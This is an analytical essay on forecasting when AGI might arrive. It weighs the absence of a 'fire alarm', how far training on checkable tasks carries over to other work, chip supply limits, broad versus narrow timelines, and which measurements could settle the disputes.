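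### Waiting for an unmistakable sign is a mistake

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three quarters of the students who sat alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky concludes that people can usually see the smoke but don't want to be the only one to panic, so a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable.

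Yudkowsky argues that there will be no "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning no signal that gets people to agree it is close. Even the people closest to an invention often can't see it coming. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers achieved powered flight, Wilbur told his brother it was 50 years away. Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of AI experts at a conference to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them made tentative suggestions. If experts who call AGI decades away can't say what will still be impossible in two years, he thinks they have little basis for that estimate.

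These points limit how far the lack of a sign can lower a forecast, but they aren't evidence that AGI is near. Suppose that an indisputable sign has a 10% chance of appearing by now if AGI is near, and a 1% chance if it isn't. Its absence then lowers a 20% forecast to 18.5%. Someone who thinks the sign would have had an 80% chance of appearing if AGI were near should lower the same forecast to about 5%. Yudkowsky is in effect arguing that 80% is too high.

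Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, replied in 2021 that the fire alarm is a misleading comparison, because people often respond to dangers that have no alarm. Evidence accumulates, and those who notice it talk to one another. A weaker signal can persuade some people, who then make it easier for others to speak. Recent events support Grace on this point. According to Wiblin, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for an international effort to manage the speed of development, so anyone who is worried about AI can now point to many others who share the worry.

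In March 2026, Christiano wrote that "we no longer have strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon", and that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. He also put progress at around the 90th percentile of his 2021 expectations.

When a milestone removes a reason to doubt near-term AGI, only people who relied on that reason should raise their forecasts. A forecaster might have lowered her probability from 20% to 5% because models couldn't do any task that takes a person an hour. Once they can, she should return to about 20%. Another forecaster, who never thought hour-long tasks were important and stayed at 20% throughout, shouldn't change his estimate. To go higher, both need evidence that favours an early date. Consistency with existing trends isn't enough, because a 15-year timeline may also be consistent with those trends.

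By November, Christiano had such evidence. He cited METR's estimate and the hundreds of mathematical results that the newest models had produced in about a month. He said those results would have made even a decade very productive. He thinks AI research could speed up in the same way, though that depends on how much it resembles mathematics.

### Gains are concentrated where answers can be checked

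Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, but warns that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check. The three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately trained their models in both, and a computer can check the answers.

The Riemann proof shows how much an automatic checker helps. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has used Claude to shorten the proof since November, from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. A mathematician cutting 99.6% of a proof by hand would worry about removing something essential. Lean checks each shorter version, so Claude can make large cuts and undo any that break the proof. There is no comparable program to confirm that a company's five-year plan still works after an AI has removed most of it.

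Models are improving at work without such checks but are still weak at it. In the first half of 2026, for example, an AI-run shop in San Francisco lost $30,000 in about three months, and the best model fully completed only about 3% of a set of month-long office assignments.

The disagreement is about *spillover*, meaning how much training on problems with checkable answers improves a model at everything else. If spillover is strong, more of the same training may be enough to reach AGI. If it is weak, companies could end up with models that are superhuman at mathematics but can't manage a café. Wiblin says that four years after ChatGPT came out, outsiders still know almost nothing about how strong spillover is.

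Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, assumes that AI's ability at one kind of task will largely carry over to others. In ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he reasons that AI research is "much less intellectually demanding than solving the Riemann Hypothesis", so AI should soon be able to automate it. He is ranking tasks by how hard people find them, the same mistake that made chess look like the highest form of intelligence. He grants that models still lack "domain-specific knowledge, context, know-how" but treats these as practical details, although in most jobs they are a large part of what distinguishes an experienced employee from a capable newcomer.

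Wang may still be right about AI research, because much of it can be scored automatically. Researchers can measure whether a new training method makes a model better at predicting text, and an AI system can try a thousand variations. If skill at checkable work is enough to automate AI research, the automated researchers could then look for ways to teach models skills that are harder to check. Doubts about spillover are therefore a much stronger objection to the claim that today's methods lead straight to AGI than to the claim that they lead there through automated research. But someone still has to decide what the new models should be good at, and those decisions can't be scored automatically.

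In an interview that R&D World covered in spring 2026, Greg Brockman called current models "very jagged", superhuman at some tasks and poor at some very basic ones, but predicted that even their weakest abilities would soon be good enough for almost any intellectual task on a computer. Gary Marcus, in the same article, says he has heard for 25 years that a little more data will fix the problem next year. He argues that models go wrong when a task differs from their training, and that building ever larger models no longer produces worthwhile gains. His argument about unfamiliar tasks still has support, but later results have weakened his claim about scale. He made it in October 2025, after the disappointment over GPT-5, and in the ten months after GPT-5's release the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by another 12 points.

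Weak spillover makes a mathematical or programming milestone more likely in a world where AGI is far off, which moves our forecaster's likelihood ratio towards 1. It doesn't have this effect on milestones in work that can't be marked automatically, such as an AI-run café starting to compete with its neighbours.

### Missing abilities and scarce chips may slow things down

People learn while they work. A new shopkeeper, for example, finds out within weeks which supplier is always late. Today's models learn mainly during training, and afterwards depend on notes they can carry from one task to the next. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, a test in which models play a complex board game repeatedly. The results suggest that AI struggles to learn from experience. Wiblin lists other abilities that may be mostly missing, such as learning from few examples, coping with very unfamiliar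 situations and having original insights.

Forecasts that AI progress will stall until models gain some missing ability have a mixed record. In late 2025, many people in the industry believed AI agents would not be useful until models could learn continually or improved in some other major way. Useful agents arrived within about two months. Wiblin says that, as far as he can tell, there had been no progress on any of the supposed obstacles, and companies had simply used more computing power and reinforcement learning.

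Steve Newman set a similar condition for AGI in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written in early 2025. He expected that AGI within three or four years would take at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models. He meant new techniques, not just better models, and suspected that one of them would have to be continuous learning. If Wiblin is right about how agents improved, there was no such breakthrough in 2025. A forecaster can conclude either that agents improved without bringing AGI much closer or that Newman's condition was too strict. The second is more plausible than it was two years ago, since others who thought a breakthrough was necessary turned out to be wrong about agents.

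But agents only had to become useful, whereas AGI has to do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as people, including learning a new job. A company could partly compensate by retraining its models every week on the previous week's work, but nobody has shown that this would match what a new employee learns in a month.

Chips are a more predictable limit. Wiblin reports that the computing power available for AI is tripling every year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. AI companies can grow faster than that for a while by buying chips that would otherwise go into phones and game consoles. But if they use 10% of the world's output today and double their share each year, they will have 80% after three years, and from then on they can grow only about as fast as chip production and design allow. Wiblin expects the industry to be using a huge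 fraction of all chips by 2030. Prices already show signs of scarcity. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the price of renting an Nvidia chip from 2022 rose by 50%, even though much better ones were available.

A slowdown after 2030 would make AGI less likely in each later year. A constant 5% chance per year from 2027 gives a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, but if the yearly chance falls to 2% after 2030, the 2036 figure is 28%. Anyone who expects this slowdown should also become more pessimistic about AGI arriving soon if 2030 passes without it, because the period of easiest growth will be over.

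AI companies still have room to spend more on letting models think for longer. Redwood Research estimates that AI costs about 3% as much as human labour on METR's tasks, so a model could think roughly 30 times as long before it cost as much as a person. Companies might pay that much for the most valuable work, such as replacing their own highly paid researchers. Performance would jump once, and then progress would return to its previous rate.

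The philosopher Toby Ord thinks there are too many unknowns to pick a narrow range of dates. "You should have neither short timelines nor long timelines — but broad timelines," he writes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His first reason is that very smart and well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he discusses 14 common mistakes, including the assumption that AI research is just hill-climbing, a steady series of small improvements. Wiblin gives Ord's median as 2038 for AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of science. Ord can't rule out that it will arrive within nine months.

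His advice is mainly about the prior, and a broad forecast can still move a long way when the evidence favours one view over another. Suppose the forecaster equally trusts three experts, who give near-term AGI a chance of 90%, 50% and 5%. Her average is 48%. A milestone then occurs that they had given probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, respectively. If the milestone changes only how much she trusts each expert, she should now weight them 3 to 2 to 1, which raises her forecast to 63%.

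The average depends on whom she asks. If two more experts agreed with the one at 5%, she would start at 31% instead of 48%, even though nobody had offered a new argument. Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of AGI, and if so, averaging the answers makes little sense. Sarma and colleagues think definitions explain part of it, but they note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

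### AGI is no single threshold

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the question. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. The first test made it clear to everyone watching that the bomb worked, and the bomb changed the world at once. They argue that AGI will neither be so clearly recognizable nor have such an immediate effect.

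They imagine a much more competent version of OpenAI's o3, which can search the web and run programs, to show why nobody will notice when AGI arrives. This system would be superhuman at chess because it could download a chess engine, and it might meet several definitions of AGI, but it would probably still fail badly at many real-world tasks. People with different jobs in mind for it would disagree about whether it was AGI.

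They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and computers did, because companies have to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and governments have to write rules. They also distinguish a system's *capability* from its *power*. A system may be able to plan a medical experiment, but people decide whether it is allowed to perform one on patients. Because a system's release doesn't settle whether it will transform the economy, they conclude that we can identify AGI only in retrospect.

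This argument is about the meaning of AGI and what follows from it, and it has little effect on a forecast with a fixed definition. A parent can predict that a four-year-old will read by the age of eight, and count her first written word as evidence, even though no particular day separates children who can't read from those who can. Similarly, a forecaster can give a probability that some AI system will do nearly all cognitive tasks by the end of 2036, even if nobody will agree on the month when it began to.

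The argument is stronger against people who treat AGI as a point on a scale. Brockman said in an interview that he was "70 to 80% there". He could have meant that AI does most of the tasks he would want from an AGI, that most of the time needed to reach AGI has passed, or that he is fairly sure AGI has already arrived. These readings would lead to quite different forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can speed up its own development without limit, because of bottlenecks such as cost, the need for real-world data and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. But they concede that they could be wrong, that the effects might then be abrupt, and that the world needs early warning. They add that no definition of AGI captures this danger, since AGI and recursive self-improvement could each exist without the other. By their reasoning, METR's measurements at Anthropic are more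 important than any declaration that AGI has arrived.

### Disagreements that measurements could settle

A good deal of this dispute concerns facts that somebody could find out well before 2036.

| Open question | A measurement that would help | Result that would favour near-term AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Is progress still accelerating? | The next records on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Scores repeatedly above the range that the current trend predicts |
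| How much does AI speed up AI research? | METR's study repeated at several companies, with public data | A speed-up that grows with each generation of models |
| How strong is spillover? | Two copies of a model, only one of them trained further on mathematics and code, compared on messy work by judges who don't know which is which | The extra training helps nearly as much on messy work |
| Do chips or researchers limit progress? | Research teams given different amounts of AI help and computing power | AI help speeds up a team even when it gets no extra chips |
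| Can models learn on the job? | The same model's performance in its first week and its twentieth | Improvement as fast as a new employee's |

Epoch AI has published a testable forecast for the index. Under this forecast, a model that sets a new record on 1 January 2027 should score about 170, with a 90% chance of scoring between 166 and 176. If scores had kept rising at the pace of the older models, the record would be around 147 by then. A single score would fall outside the range fairly often by chance, but several scores above it, or several below it, would show that the pace had changed.

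According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has proposed another measure of pace by publishing how the *perplexity* of its models after their initial training has changed over time and asking other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. If the model typically gives the correct piece a probability of 1/10, its perplexity is 10, as though it were choosing at random among ten options. There is no pass mark for models to reach, and no one has to decide which tasks matter. However, the measure works only if every company uses the same text and no model has seen it in training, and there is no known way to infer from a model's perplexity how well it would run a shop.

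People who want to use such measurements have to agree beforehand on how to interpret them. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments set triggers for reconsidering long timelines, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. Ryan Greenblatt's observations suggest that AI had already met the software trigger by the spring, at least for projects whose results are easy to check. That did not end the argument, because people with long timelines had never doubted that AI could become good at checkable work. A trigger that could change their minds would have to involve something they expect AI to fail at.

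Newman's list of signs shows the same problem. He wrote that on a fast path to AGI, nearly all of them should be visible in 2026. Some clearly are, including heavy spending on data centres, longer tasks in everyday use and astonishing results in mathematics. But others aren't, such as a new technique for continuous learning and dependable work on problems without a right answer. He said that slow progress on several signs would be strong evidence that AGI isn't close, but also that AI's superhuman strengths might make up for one or two weaknesses. The list would be more useful if he had said which signs could compensate for which.

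Measurement can't settle which definition of AGI to use, or whether a prior for AGI should be based on unsolved conjectures or on ambitious technologies. Several of the other questions are hard to answer mainly because the data are private. Wiblin suspects that AI companies already know from their own experiments how strong spillover is. The companies could also compare research teams that have more chips with teams that have fewer, without waiting for a new generation of models. Outsiders will have to guess at the answers until the companies publish them.
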